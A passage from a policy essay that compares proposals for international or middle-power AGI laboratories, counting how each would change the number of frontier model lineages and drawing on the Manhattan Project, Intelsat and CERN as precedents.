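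The narrower rule may be deliberate. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes a companion note which argues that a project should restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, partly to win over industry. The note's author is unsure whether this is technically feasible. That doubt is reasonable, because a model that programs well enough to sell would probably also be useful for building AI. On Belfield's 2024 projections, a cap of 10^27 FLOP falls between the generation of models expected around 2025 and the next one, so companies could keep their existing models but would soon need permission to replace them.

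### The comparison with other ways of building AGI

Forethought compares its project with three alternatives. One is a government project run by the United States alone, which would have less bureaucracy and might be easier to secure because fewer people would have access. But including partners would make it harder for one country to use AGI to establish a dictatorship. It would also make the project more legitimate and formal sharing of benefits more likely. By combining resources, the partners might increase the project's lead over competitors, which would leave more room to pause and reduce the pressure to build dangerous military systems.

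Leaving AGI development to regulated private companies would avoid concentrating so much power, and would probably lead to more innovation. The argument for a joint project is that a monopoly would reduce racing and leave more time to deal with misalignment, while governments would improve security. As with MAGIC, the extra time depends on the project having a real monopoly.

A project under the United Nations would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, whose absence could lead to racing or conflict. Forethought prefers a smaller coalition because it is more feasible, makes fewer concessions to authoritarian governments and does not depend on agreement in the Security Council. Belfield sees similar trade-offs. He ranks an allied project above private and purely national ones on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding an adversarial race and resistance to misuse, but second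 on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are judgements, and he says the debate is still open.

Forethought tentatively considers an international project the most desirable feasible option. Its main worries are that the project would be very unusual, might make worse decisions than well-regulated companies, and would concentrate power. It describes the proposal as a work in progress and does not plan to pursue the subject further. In a footnote to the newsletter edition of Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the author reports growing doubts about the proposal. The author now expects a milder acceleration from AI that improves its own software, and thinks it more likely than before that companies will solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. Either would weaken the case for a monopoly.

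The proposal's prospects also depend on what American leaders expect from AI. If they expect it to matter about as much as electricity or the internet, the main attraction is sharing the cost. If they expect it to improve itself very rapidly, they may accept much larger sacrifices, and other countries may make much more serious threats, such as cutting off chip supplies or attacking data centres. Forethought thinks a joint project is more likely in the second case, but that the first case is more likely.

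*Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* proposes the more modest alternative of leaving development to one or more companies, encouraging people around the world to buy shares in them, and protecting those shares from government seizure. It argues that this would be more practical than following the model of the Manhattan Project, CERN or Intelsat, especially if AGI is close. Wider share ownership would not make this a joint project, and would not by itself end any lineage or create a new one.

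### A gradual merger

Brundage also wants the United States to lead at first, joined by the other Five Eyes countries, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, with some form of partnership with the EU. But he hopes every country will eventually take part, and thinks the members could not put off the question of China for long. He is unsure how his civilian project should deal with military uses of AI.

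The work would proceed in four overlapping steps. First, members would aim to secure chips and data centres against the most capable states. Second, they would do safety research together, test one another's models and agree on how much risk to accept. Third, they would combine computing power, engineers and trade secrets to train one or a few systems far more capable than humans. Finally, they would share the benefits, mostly through remote access and weaker versions of the model. Brundage puts security first because thieves could otherwise take whatever the project built.

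Companies could merge gradually. One might commit 1% of its computing power, then raise that to 3% after a rival matched it. Companies could also sign contracts that took effect only after enough others had signed. These arrangements would protect each company from giving up its position while the others race ahead, but they also make the effect on the number of developers hard to predict. In the first two steps, companies would keep their own models, so no line of models would end. A company that had pooled half of its computing power could still train a base model with the rest, and Brundage sets no date by which it must stop.

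He thinks the main obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan that suits both companies and governments. He suggests reasons for companies to join, including protection from harsher regulation or nationalisation, new revenue and prestige. He leaves open how they would sell what the project produced, and expects governments would have to grant exemptions from competition law.

The other two designs fill only part of this gap. Under Forethought's plan, the winning laboratory would get a very large contract, while the losers could buy non-voting shares in the organisation that had taken their main business. Belfield would let them adapt and sell the partnership's models, which is a real business but probably much less valuable than owning a frontier model. The difficulty for allied governments is that they would pay for a project in which the United States made most of the decisions.

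### Which clauses would reduce the number of developers

Three kinds of clause could end the separate American lineages. The first is exclusivity: an exclusive licence would deny rivals permission to compete, and exclusive access to the newest chips would deny them the means. Belfield relies on chips, and Forethought also considers reserving the most advanced ones for the project. The second is a compute cap, which only Forethought includes and which would stop rivals from training larger models even if they had the chips. The third is a contract with a laboratory, which would move an existing lineage into the project if the laboratory gave up its separate frontier work.

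The following table applies the counting rule to five American and three Chinese lineages. It assumes that Chinese developers carry on.

| Terms of the project | American-led lineages | N after |
|---|---|---|
| Outside frontier training ends, and one laboratory gets the contract | 1 | 4 |
| Outside frontier training ends, and three laboratories train separate base models for the project | 3 | 6 |
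| One laboratory works only for the project, and the others carry on | 5 | 8 |
| The project builds a new laboratory, and all five companies carry on | 6 | 9 |

If states drop both the exclusive access and the cap, the project no longer reduces the number of developers. A contract alone replaces a private lineage with a joint one, and without the contract the project adds a developer. The arrangement in the second row would let developers check one another, like the network of laboratories in the MAGIC paper, and it may be the best compromise for safety. Neither Belfield nor Forethought proposes quite this arrangement, though Forethought allows for more than one contractor.

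The Chinese lineages remain even in the first row. If China stopped frontier training, Forethought would offer it cheap access to the models, a share of the profits and a promise not to use AI against its sovereignty. If China accepted, the number of lineages would fall to one. If it refused, it would lose AI-related trade with the members but would be the project's only competitor.

### Britain and the Manhattan Project

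Britain merged a strategic technology project into an American one during the Second World War, when the Manhattan Project largely absorbed the British atomic bomb programme, known as Tube Alloys. In 1941 a British committee concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible, and British scientists were then ahead of the Americans in some respects. The United States soon spent far more, and by early 1943 it had cut off most of the exchange of information with Britain. Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt restored the exchange by signing the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943, and Britain sent many of its leading atomic scientists to North America.

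The agreement created a committee of American, British and Canadian representatives and required British and American consent before either country used the bomb against anyone else. Britain formally agreed in July 1945 to the bomb's use against Japan, so Belfield's claim that the United States excluded Britain and Canada from decision-making is a little too strong. Still, the right of consent gave Britain little influence over a project that the Americans built, paid for and guarded.

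The merger lasted three years. In August 1946, President Truman signed the McMahon Act, which severely restricted the sharing of atomic information with other countries, including Britain. When Congress passed the act, most members did not know about the Quebec Agreement, which was still secret. British ministers decided in January 1947 to build their own bomb, and Britain tested one in October 1952. William Penney, who led the design work, had been at Los Alamos during the war. Close cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had built a hydrogen bomb.

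The merger ended one programme and also helped train people for its successor. An allied AI project might do the same, since engineers who left it would know how to train a frontier model, although they would still need the computers. The British case also suggests that the stronger partner may break a merger. A promise between heads of government did not bind Congress, and Britain could not take back its share of the work. Forethought's shutdown switches and divided weights address this danger, whereas Belfield's partnership relies on the allies' freedom to leave. A merger that lasted three years would cover two or three generations of models on Belfield's schedule, which is perhaps long enough to matter during a critical period but much too short for a permanent settlement.

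### Intelsat

Intelsat's monopoly lasted longer. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) traces Intelsat's origins to the Cold War, when the United States wanted an early success in space and influence in developing countries. It also wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a private network that mainly served rich countries. In 1962, Congress created a company, COMSAT, to set up a global satellite communications system with other nations. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements in August 1964. The first satellite was launched in April 1965, and the system reached every inhabited region by 1969.

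Each member's share of the vote depended on its expected use of the system. The United States began with about 60%, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5% as new members joined. Fourteen kinds of important decision also required 12.5 percentage points from other members, so the United States needed some European support. For a few urgent subjects, including budgets and launches, this requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 points, so the Europeans could not block these decisions indefinitely. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

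The allies accepted American control partly because it was temporary. New agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, began to transfer management away from COMSAT and made it easier for members to set up separate systems. Intelsat faced competition from domestic satellites in the 1970s, regional satellites in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Its members privatised it in 2001, after 37 years as an intergovernmental body. By Forethought's account, its near-monopoly lasted only a little over a decade.

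Forethought's draft treaty copies the interim arrangement. Members would agree on permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. This might persuade allies to accept a weak position at first, as it did in 1964. It would also give every member a date at which to demand the right to build its own system. An AI monopoly could end earlier, because companies already know how to train frontier models and would keep much of that knowledge while the project ran.

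Intelsat is also an imperfect example of absorption. AT&T had plans and some of the best technology, but no working global network to give up. Intelsat mostly prevented a private monopoly from forming, which is easier than taking a profitable business away from several companies. It also paid outside companies to build its satellites, so the skills remained in industry. The United States also had the advantage of controlling the rockets. Today, as Forethought notes, private companies own nearly all the AI chips, and the United States depends on allies to make them. The allies could therefore ask for better terms than they got in 1964, though the talks might take longer.

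### Washington's position in late 2026

Current American policy is based on the companies remaining separate. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap as reliance on tech firms*, the one-page document calls for each company to have internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee to follow up on problems. It creates no enforceable federal requirements. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

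The administration has since added deadlines. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. If the audits work, they could provide some of the expertise that Belfield's regulators would need. But the accord gives no company a reason to end its own line of models. IANS describes Washington's strategy as managing the risks without slowing development. That strategy conflicts with any clause that would stop five successful companies from training their next models.

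Cooperation with allies is moving faster on the supply chain. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that in November the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's new name for AI.) The signatories will work together to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology and to protect the infrastructure AI depends on. The declaration resembles an early part of Belfield's chip agreement, but the Netherlands and Taiwan, whose firms matter most to the allies' leverage, did not sign it.

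The declaration may make a joint laboratory less likely. It helps the United States secure supplies for its companies without offering allies votes, model weights or a share of the profits. It also commits the signatories to act against economic coercion and supply disruptions, which would make it awkward for them to threaten to withhold chips. American and Chinese officials have discussed warning each other about serious AI incidents, though VOA reported in November that the mechanism was not yet working. Belfield put such agreements with adversaries in his final phase, but the United States is pursuing them without a partnership.

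Under present policy, an allied project with an effective monopoly looks very unlikely. Forethought works out the details in case some event suddenly changes political opinion. Governments would then have to choose quickly which clauses to adopt and, as with MAGIC, might keep only the laboratory.

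## A consortium of middle powers without the United States

Belfield discusses an allied project without the United States mainly as a threat and considers it a poor second choice. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's Blueprint of November 2025 makes it the main plan. Charles Martinet led the drafting, and his 28 co-authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and researchers at institutions in France, Germany, Britain, Sweden and South Korea. They argue that a partnership of middle powers, which they call "AI bridge powers", can build frontier models, and that its members need such models to protect their sovereignty, economies and security.

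The plan would not stop any American or Chinese developer. If it worked, it would add at least one frontier lineage to the eight or nine that exist.

### Losing access to foreign models

According to Martinet and colleagues, middle powers face a choice between dependency and weakness. A country that relies on American or Chinese models gives the United States or China leverage over it, since either could copy its data, degrade or end the service, or keep the best capabilities for itself. A country that limits its use of AI to avoid this may fall behind economically and militarily. Uppsala University (2026), where one of the co-authors works, repeated this argument in August and warned that a country limiting its use of AI could lose entire economic sectors.

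Anthropic announced that it would extend access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, in June 2026, the US government told the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. It also barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public. It later lifted both restrictions. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), by Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, calls the episode a reminder of how much the world depends on Washington's whims.

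In *The Moonshot*, an essay from the days after the cut-off, Leicht (2026) argues that the administration was worried about cybersecurity at home, used export controls because they were the quickest tool, and did not seriously consider the effect on allies. Such neglect is in some ways worse than deliberate pressure, because allies cannot negotiate with a government that wants nothing from them.

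Reactions in Europe varied. The European AI Forum, in *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call — This Is the Reckoning* (2026), demanded an immediate summit on AI sovereignty. The German Marshall Fund, in *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, wanted a transatlantic forum to settle such disputes. Britain had a separate worry. That summer, for the first time, Anthropic did not give the UK's AI safety institute access to its latest model, according to The National's *As Trump’s America goes it alone on AI* (2026).

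The cut-off shows that the danger is real, but it was brief, and a country that loses access for a short time needs a fallback more than it needs the best model. Open-weight models are the obvious candidate, but Martinet and colleagues give four reasons not to rely on them. Licences may forbid some uses, as Meta's Llama licence forbids most military ones. Security agencies will probably block the release of weights once open models become dangerous enough. The leading developers can widen the gap by reinvesting their profits. Followers have to keep paying to catch up while their economies run on inferior systems.

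The point about licences is weak, because a licence gives little control over a state that already has the weights. The point about security agencies is much stronger, and the events of June support it. A government that withholds a finished commercial product from its allies is unlikely to let a company publish the weights of a more capable one.

The Blueprint compares the partnership with three alternatives: importing closed models, adopting open ones and supporting national companies. By its assessment, only the partnership does well on all three of capability, sovereignty and cost. But the comparison is not quite fair, because it measures the alternatives' actual record against the hoped-for results of a partnership that does not exist.

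### Five arguments that the partnership could succeed

The case for pooling computing power is that states could share the cost of training a model, which stays the same however many people later use it. Each state could then pay for its own use of the model, since the cost of running it grows with use. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter version of the memo, compares training to writing a book and use to printing copies.

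The members would start far behind the United States and China in computing power. In the dataset that the Blueprint uses, the United States had the equivalent of about 1,079,000 H100 chips in October 2025, China had 231,000, and the other G7 countries had 79,000 between them. Martinet and colleagues rely on Europe's planned computing capacity. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer already had 24,000 processors, France expected another large machine in 2026, and five EU gigafactories were to have more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. They value the EU's commitments at over €20 billion. They compare this with a projected cost of $6.6 billion for a leading training run in 2028 and $20.6 billion for the computers, though their notes cite some forecasts several times higher.

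Nearly all of these chips would come from American companies, as the notes to the Blueprint acknowledge. The partnership would therefore replace dependence on American models with dependence on American chips. This is still an improvement, because a chip keeps working after a government stops further sales, while access to a model can end overnight. But the United States could block the next generation of the partnership's models.

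Martinet and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers who list machine learning as their field on Google Scholar as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. They think a partnership could "call home" many of these people with high salaries, good computers and a mission they believe in.

The figure is less impressive than it looks. It includes a Canadian who has worked in California for fifteen years, so it measures how many people the members could invite, not how many would come. Citations also reflect published research, whereas much of the skill needed for a very large training run is recent, practical and secret. The Blueprint itself uses Meta as evidence that money and computers are not enough without a critical mass of leading researchers. Meta could offer pay that few governments would consider, so its difficulties suggest that the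 partnership could struggle too.

The argument about data is more modest. Most training text is already public. The main expense is paying specialists to write, label and correct examples, and the members could share that cost. They could also contribute data held by their governments and industries, and some companies might provide more in return for preferential access or a licence. The Blueprint does not quantify any of this. Data-protection law could restrict sharing, though France's national computing agency and the University of Bristol are working on federated learning, in which each site trains on its own data and shares only the results.

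The members would share pre-training and then concentrate on areas where new algorithms might matter more than scale, such as reasoning and trustworthiness. The Blueprint recommends many small exploratory projects alongside a few large ones. It cites DeepSeek and Mistral as precedents, since both spent less than the leaders and achieved results that it describes as "below but comparable to" the frontier.

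Finally, there may be an unmet demand for reliable AI. Companies in high-value industries want to control and trust their tools before using them widely. Martinet and colleagues do not estimate the size of this market, but they think middle powers could become trusted suppliers because of their data-protection rules, courts and responsive governments. American developers have strong reasons to make their own models more reliable, but they cannot promise foreign customers that Washington will never interrupt the service. The events of June probably strengthened this argument more than the other four.

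### The institution, its members and its budget

The partnership would have a few core sites rather than one in each member state, because researchers need to work near one another. Some computing could be spread over data centres in several countries, although concentrated computing would perform somewhat better. Members could contribute money, computers, data or staff. They might receive equal rights to the models, or rights in proportion to their contributions. Other states could take part as research partners without becoming full members.

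Member governments would oversee appointed managers, who would run the project without seeking agreement on every decision. The founders would choose whether to license the models, run them from a central service or publish the weights. The Blueprint draws on CERN, Airbus, Intelsat, the Human Genome Project and the fusion reactor ITER, but says all would need major changes to move as fast as AI does.

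The Blueprint has no list of members, total budget, voting rules or dated timetable. It says only that the infrastructure would cost tens of billions of dollars, that existing and planned computers could probably produce frontier models "in the next few years", and that states need to act quickly. The omissions may be deliberate, since the memo leaves such choices to the founders, but a finance ministry could do little with so few details.

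Leicht supplies the missing figures as informed guesses. He would start with the EU, Canada and Australia. Britain, Japan and South Korea would have an open invitation, but he doubts they would reliably join, because they need American protection and Washington could offer them better terms to stay out. The project would cost about $500 billion over four years and need roughly 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-generation chips, perhaps six times as many as the gigafactories were meant to provide. If all went well, it might deploy a frontier model about two years after its launch. Members would commit most of their money and equipment in advance, and a state that left could not take its contribution back.

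### One base model with several national versions

The members could pool pre-training to produce one base model, which each could then tune for its own languages, laws and public services. All these versions would belong to a single lineage. If the base model were at the frontier, the number of frontier lineages would therefore rise from eight to nine, however many countries had their own version.

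The national versions would share any fault from pre-training, just as models tuned from someone else's open weights do. But the members would be better placed to find it, because they would own the training data and the records of the training run. They could search for planted text or trace an odd behaviour to its source. Having several national teams examine one model is a useful safeguard, but it is not equivalent to having several independent models, since all the teams might miss a flaw that comes from the method itself.

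The Blueprint recommends "a few, but diverse" large projects that train the biggest and most secure models. If separate teams each trained a base model with their own methods, the partnership could add two or three lineages instead of one. But the argument for sharing fixed costs strongly favours a single base model, and the memo does not resolve this tension. The table starts from eight lineages and counts each independent base model separately.

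| What the partnership does | N after |
|---|---|
| Trains one shared base model at the frontier, which members tune | 9 |
| Trains three independent base models at the frontier | 11 |
| Trains a shared base model that stays behind the frontier | 8 |

Martinet and colleagues expect some benefit for safety from a new developer that puts responsible development first. Other laboratories might have to follow its example to keep their best researchers, but they might also cite a government-funded rival as a reason to hurry. A partnership several months behind the leaders would probably have little effect either way.

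### What the members' own companies would do

Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada already train their own models. The Blueprint proposes no ban, purchase or merger that would make such companies stop. It says the partnership would let them "focus on downstream developments", meaning post-training, applications and industry-specific innovations. It compares the shared model to a public utility, which would save private firms from duplicating basic capacity.

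The most natural reading is that the companies would survive but gradually give up pre-training, becoming customers of the joint laboratory, and perhaps suppliers of data, but not part of it. Some independent lineages would end, but none at the frontier, so the number of frontier lineages would still rise by one. If Mistral reached the frontier first and then gave up pre-training in favour of the partnership, the joint lineage would replace Mistral's and the number would stay the same.

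The companies probably would not accept this role. Mistral has just raised $3.5 billion for its data centres, according to The National, and a company with that much invested in computing is unlikely to hand its core work to a public laboratory. The partnership would also compete with Mistral for engineers and chips. Leicht would avoid the conflict by buying roughly half of the middle powers' AI sector for about $25 billion. His project would take in teams from Mistral and from Cohere/Aleph Alpha, a Canadian-German merger, but discard their organisations, which he considers failed models. Absorbing the companies would end their lineages. The count at the frontier would again be nine, because none of them is there now.

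### The argument that a consortium would trail

Leicht's essay also contains the best case against attempting this on a smaller budget. He argues that the published cost of a final training run leaves out most of the computing a frontier developer uses. Researchers run many experiments that lead nowhere, post-training has become much more expensive, and AI agents now write and run a large part of the code. He therefore considers the low figures quoted for DeepSeek very misleading.

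Another problem is that the best agents come from American companies, which use their strongest versions internally and can refuse to sell them to a competitor. A new laboratory without good agents would work more slowly, so it would take longer to build its own, while the leaders kept improving theirs. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026), an interview recorded the same month, Leicht predicts that the gap between open and closed models, which he puts at about four months, will grow. Distillation also gets harder when the best models are no longer sold publicly.

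The head start from hiring experienced people may not last. Leicht describes recruitment from the leading laboratories as more or less legal industrial espionage, because engineers bring their methods with them. As the laboratories compartmentalize their staff, each recruit will know less. Even if a consortium reached the frontier, it would stay there for only about three months unless it could pay for the next model. American developers pay for theirs partly with revenue from large consumer and business markets, which the consortium would have to build or protect with subsidies.

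The Blueprint replies that success does not depend on scale alone. The partnership would not have to satisfy shareholders or win market share, so it could put more of its resources into research. It could also leave its members to run the models, and concentrate on general reasoning and reliability instead of competing in every product. Later evidence only partly supports this argument. The best Chinese open-weight developers have shown that laboratories with less computing power can produce strong models, but these developers still trail the American leaders. Efficient methods seem to help a laboratory follow the leaders, but they have not yet helped one overtake them, and the leaders can copy any method that becomes known.

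The memo also argues that a partnership would be worthwhile even if it fell short of the frontier, because it would bring researchers home, create good datasets, and give members some weight in negotiations over AI. If progress in AI slowed, the computers would still be useful. Yet Martinet and colleagues concede that only frontier-competitive capabilities would reduce the members' exposure to dependency and weakness. Their reasons for rejecting open-weight models also apply to a trailing partnership, since its members would use inferior systems and have to keep subsidising them.

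Leicht argues that if the United States withholds its best models and those models are decisive, having the second-best model will not protect anyone, and that if it doesn't withhold them, importing them is cheaper. This seems to overlook cases in between, such as the cut-off of June 2026, when access disappeared and then came back. A government that could switch its hospitals and tax offices to a model six months behind the best would have coped fairly well. Leicht accepts that such models reduce American leverage somewhat and provide secure access for uses that don't need the best model. But this supports building them as insurance, which should cost far less than $500 billion.

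American opposition is the other major risk. Leicht expects Washington to use tariffs, security cooperation and chip exports against the project. The members could respond by withholding chipmaking machines and materials, much as Belfield suggests, and Nvidia might lobby for them because it wants more customers. Leicht admits that this would commit the middle powers' best bargaining assets to a single risky project.

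Leicht thinks the project makes sense if frontier AI is decisive and the United States is unreliable, but he does not expect it to happen. He can think of no treasury that would fund a speculative laboratory with no clear way to earn the money back. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj calls Leicht's essay the best on the subject but objects that it could serve as an argument for doing nothing.

### Aiming for choice instead of the frontier

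Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (September 2026) sets a lower goal. It agrees that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but holds that together they could preserve "meaningful technological agency", including a choice between the two. They would need enough computing capacity to run alternative models, people who can adapt them, and contracts that allow a change of supplier, but they would not need to own the best model. A group of states could have all of this without training a base model, which would leave the number of frontier lineages at eight.

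Middle powers could cooperate through public purchasing. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* considers a "third stack", built on open-source models and varied hardware, as an alternative to American and Chinese technology. It would be viable only if a coalition combined its purchasing power by agreeing on standards for buying and using AI. Its weakness is that it depends on someone continuing to publish good open models, the strongest of which are currently Chinese.

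Winter-Levy and co-authors think the right strategy for middle powers depends on how fast the frontier moves and how far the best systems are ahead of cheap alternatives. Where the gap is small, middle powers have little need for a frontier model of their own. They need one most where progress is fast and the gap is large, but catching up would be hardest there because the leaders would have learned to prevent distillation and guard their methods. Winter-Levy and co-authors recommend securing a position in the AI supply chain that others cannot easily replace, because it helps in almost every scenario. A consortium that used this leverage to protect its chip supply could not also use it to bargain for access to American models.

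Other proposals abandon joint model-building. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) urge middle powers to compete in putting frontier AI to use in their governments and economies. In the interview, Leicht favours hosting data centres for American companies in return for the same access that American customers have. The contracts would give those companies a reason to lobby against another cut-off. Chatham House describes full alignment with one superpower, in exchange for guaranteed access, as the most coherent path for many states. The June order applied to close American allies too, so these states would need a much firmer guarantee than friendly relations provide.

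### What governments have promised in 2026

In January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for an "alliance of middle powers" in response to what he saw as the breakdown of the American-led order. He was not proposing an AI laboratory. By the time he visited Europe in September, officials and members of parliament in London were discussing AI as one field for such an alliance, according to The National. The specific proposals he brought included a bank to finance defence industries.

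On 21 September the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), 22 political leaders endorsed it, including those of Canada, Germany, Australia, Spain, Singapore and the European Commission. They asked companies to test models before release and admit independent evaluators. They also asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and asked UN members to explore a new institution that could verify compliance. The call is not binding, and the leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the endorsers. By the end of October the call had more than 30 endorsements, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

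The Paris call for AI safety and security followed in November. BetaKit reports that Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the promises. Mistral and Cohere signed as developers responsible for their own models, alongside the American companies that a consortium would be trying to match.

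These agreements concern how developers should behave. None of them requires signatories to pay for chips or train a model together. Joint development may even conflict with cooperation on rules, since a government that helps build a frontier model acquires an interest in lenient rules for it.

A few statements come closer to proposing joint development. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, called in a London speech for coalitions of like-minded countries to build democratic technology as well as govern it. That could mean a frontier laboratory, but it could equally mean data centres or smaller ventures such as LawZero, the research laboratory that Canada and Germany fund together.

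China made the most explicit offer. At the BRICS+ summit, Xi Jinping proposed that members develop open-source AI with pooled computing and shared foundation models, according to Hindustan Times' *Two sides to China's open AI proposal*. A project led by China would not be a middle-power consortium, and if the shared models came from an existing Chinese developer, they would not add a new model lineage. India and France have proposed a different framework based on open-access infrastructure and privacy-preserving data sharing, but it does not include a joint frontier model.

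Many possible members are trying to keep both superpowers as partners. Kazakhstan joined the American-led supply-chain group Pax Silica in June and became a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organization three weeks later, according to The Korea Times' *As US and China form AI blocs* (2026). Indonesia also wants benefits from both. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia, which would bring much of the talent and industrial strength to a consortium, have signed the San Francisco Declaration, a separate supply-chain accord with the United States. A laboratory built to compete with American companies would endanger arrangements that already supply these states with chips, investment or protection.

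## Europe's CERN for AI and what became of it

The best-known plan for a joint laboratory without the United States is European and is named after CERN. CERN's history also provides some evidence on whether joint projects absorb national ones, because several member states ran their own particle accelerators and had to decide whether to keep them.

### How CERN began

Twelve states founded CERN by treaty when many of Europe's leading physicists were leaving for the United States. Hoos and Irgens, the chair and deputy chair of Cairne's board, see a close parallel with AI, which owes much to European scientists but which a few American companies now dominate.

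Each member state appoints one scientific and one political delegate to CERN's council. Gregory (2024) explains in *The past, present and future of UK* that members pay an annual fee in proportion to national income. In return they get a say in decisions, use of the machines, jobs and training for their citizens, and a chance to win contracts. CERN now has 25 member states and a budget of about 1.5 billion Swiss francs for 2026.

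A team under the British engineer John Adams finished CERN's first large accelerator, the Proton Synchrotron, in 1959, on schedule and below budget. For a short time it was the most powerful accelerator in the world.

The next big machine took much longer. At the end of 1964, CERN published a design for an accelerator of 300 GeV (billion electronvolts, the unit of beam energy), more than ten times as powerful as the first. *The difficult decision, taken in the 1960s* (Pestre, 1992), a preliminary history of the project, describes what followed. Nearly every member state offered a site. Britain, which paid about a quarter of CERN's budget, refused in June 1968 to take part. CERN's treaty let each member choose which programmes to join, so the others could go on without Britain, but they cut the planned cost from 1,776 million to 1,335 million francs. Germany then agreed to join, but warned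 that it would reconsider if the others did not choose its site at Drensteinfurt. Ministers were due to settle the matter in January 1970, but the meeting was called off at Germany's request.

Adams, by then the project's director, got around the dispute by proposing a cheaper machine beside the existing laboratory in Geneva. The machine reached 400 GeV in 1976 (Europhysics News, 1976).

### What happened to the national accelerators

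At first CERN did not reduce the number of accelerators in Europe. British physicists had been reluctant to join because their own machines were advanced. Britain opened two more after CERN was running: Nimrod, a 7 GeV accelerator that started work in 1964 at the Rutherford laboratory near Oxford, and NINA, at Daresbury in the north of England.

Some French physicists resented this. According to Pestre, they complained that Britain and Germany were building national machines while France sacrificed its interests to joint ventures. France had plans for a 45 GeV accelerator, and CERN's leaders stayed in close touch with senior French physicists to make sure that it did not interfere with CERN's own project. France never built the accelerator. CERN may therefore have prevented one national machine, much as Intelsat prevented a private satellite monopoly, though France could have dropped the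 plan for other reasons.

Britain changed its mind about the 300 GeV machine in December 1970. Margaret Thatcher, then education secretary, told Parliament that Britain would take part and would find the money within the existing science budget (Hansard, 1970). CERN and the British accelerators were now competing for the same money. Two weeks later Thatcher put the research council's spending on high-energy physics at about £20 million for the year, including the CERN subscription (Hansard, 1970).

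Britain gave up its national accelerators in favour of CERN's. Operators at Daresbury switched off NINA at midnight on 31 March 1977, according to STFC's *The Early Days of NINA SRS*, and Nimrod, at Rutherford, closed in 1978. Shirley Williams, then education secretary, explained in Hansard (1978) that British physicists had alternative facilities through international collaboration, and that closing the machines would free money for other fields, particularly engineering. Both laboratories stayed open. Daresbury got a machine that produces intense X-rays for other sciences, Rutherford got a neutron source, and their staff helped to build and run CERN's experiments.

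Other countries kept their machines for much longer.

| National machine | Opened | Closed | Years from CERN's founding to closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| NINA, Britain | 1966 | 1977 | 23 |
| Nimrod, Britain | 1964 | 1978 | 24 |
| Adone, Italy | 1969 | 1993 | 39 |
| HERA, Germany | 1992 | 2007 | 53 |

All four opened after CERN did. Italy and Germany kept their own programmes for decades, mostly with electron machines, which CERN did not build on a large scale until the 1980s. Britain is the clear case of absorption, which took more than 20 years from CERN's founding but only about seven from the decision to pay for the larger accelerator.

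CERN did not shut down any work outside its membership. In the late 1960s some prominent German physicists, including Werner Heisenberg, argued that Europe should not build an accelerator similar to one the Americans were already building. European governments built it anyway, so there were two similar accelerators.

By the counting rule, CERN first added a competitor and only much later replaced some of its members' accelerators. The precedent is even weaker for AI. A British minister could close Nimrod because the same public budget paid for both Nimrod and CERN. European governments do not fund OpenAI's or Google's work, so they could not end it by moving money elsewhere.

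### The Centre for Future Generations' design

The most detailed plan for a European laboratory comes from the Centre for Future Generations, formerly the International Center for Future Generations. Its 2024 report set out the budget and computing power. *Building CERN for AI* added a design for the institution in January 2025, a week after OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $100 billion programme of American data centres.

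The laboratory would cost about €31.5 billion over three years. Chips, the network between them and the buildings would take about €24.5 billion of this. Another €4.5 billion would pay 3,000 staff an average of €500,000 a year, and the rest would go on electricity and other running costs. That is about €10.5 billion a year in total, roughly six times CERN's budget. Much of the spending would have to continue after the third year, because AI chips last only about four years.

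For this money the laboratory would get 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units, each with two AI chips. The think tank estimated in 2024 that the laboratory would need this many to compete with the leading companies by 2026. That estimate now looks too low, since Leicht's 2026 plan for a middle-power laboratory calls for about 3 million chips of the same generation, more than seven times the 400,000 chips in those units.

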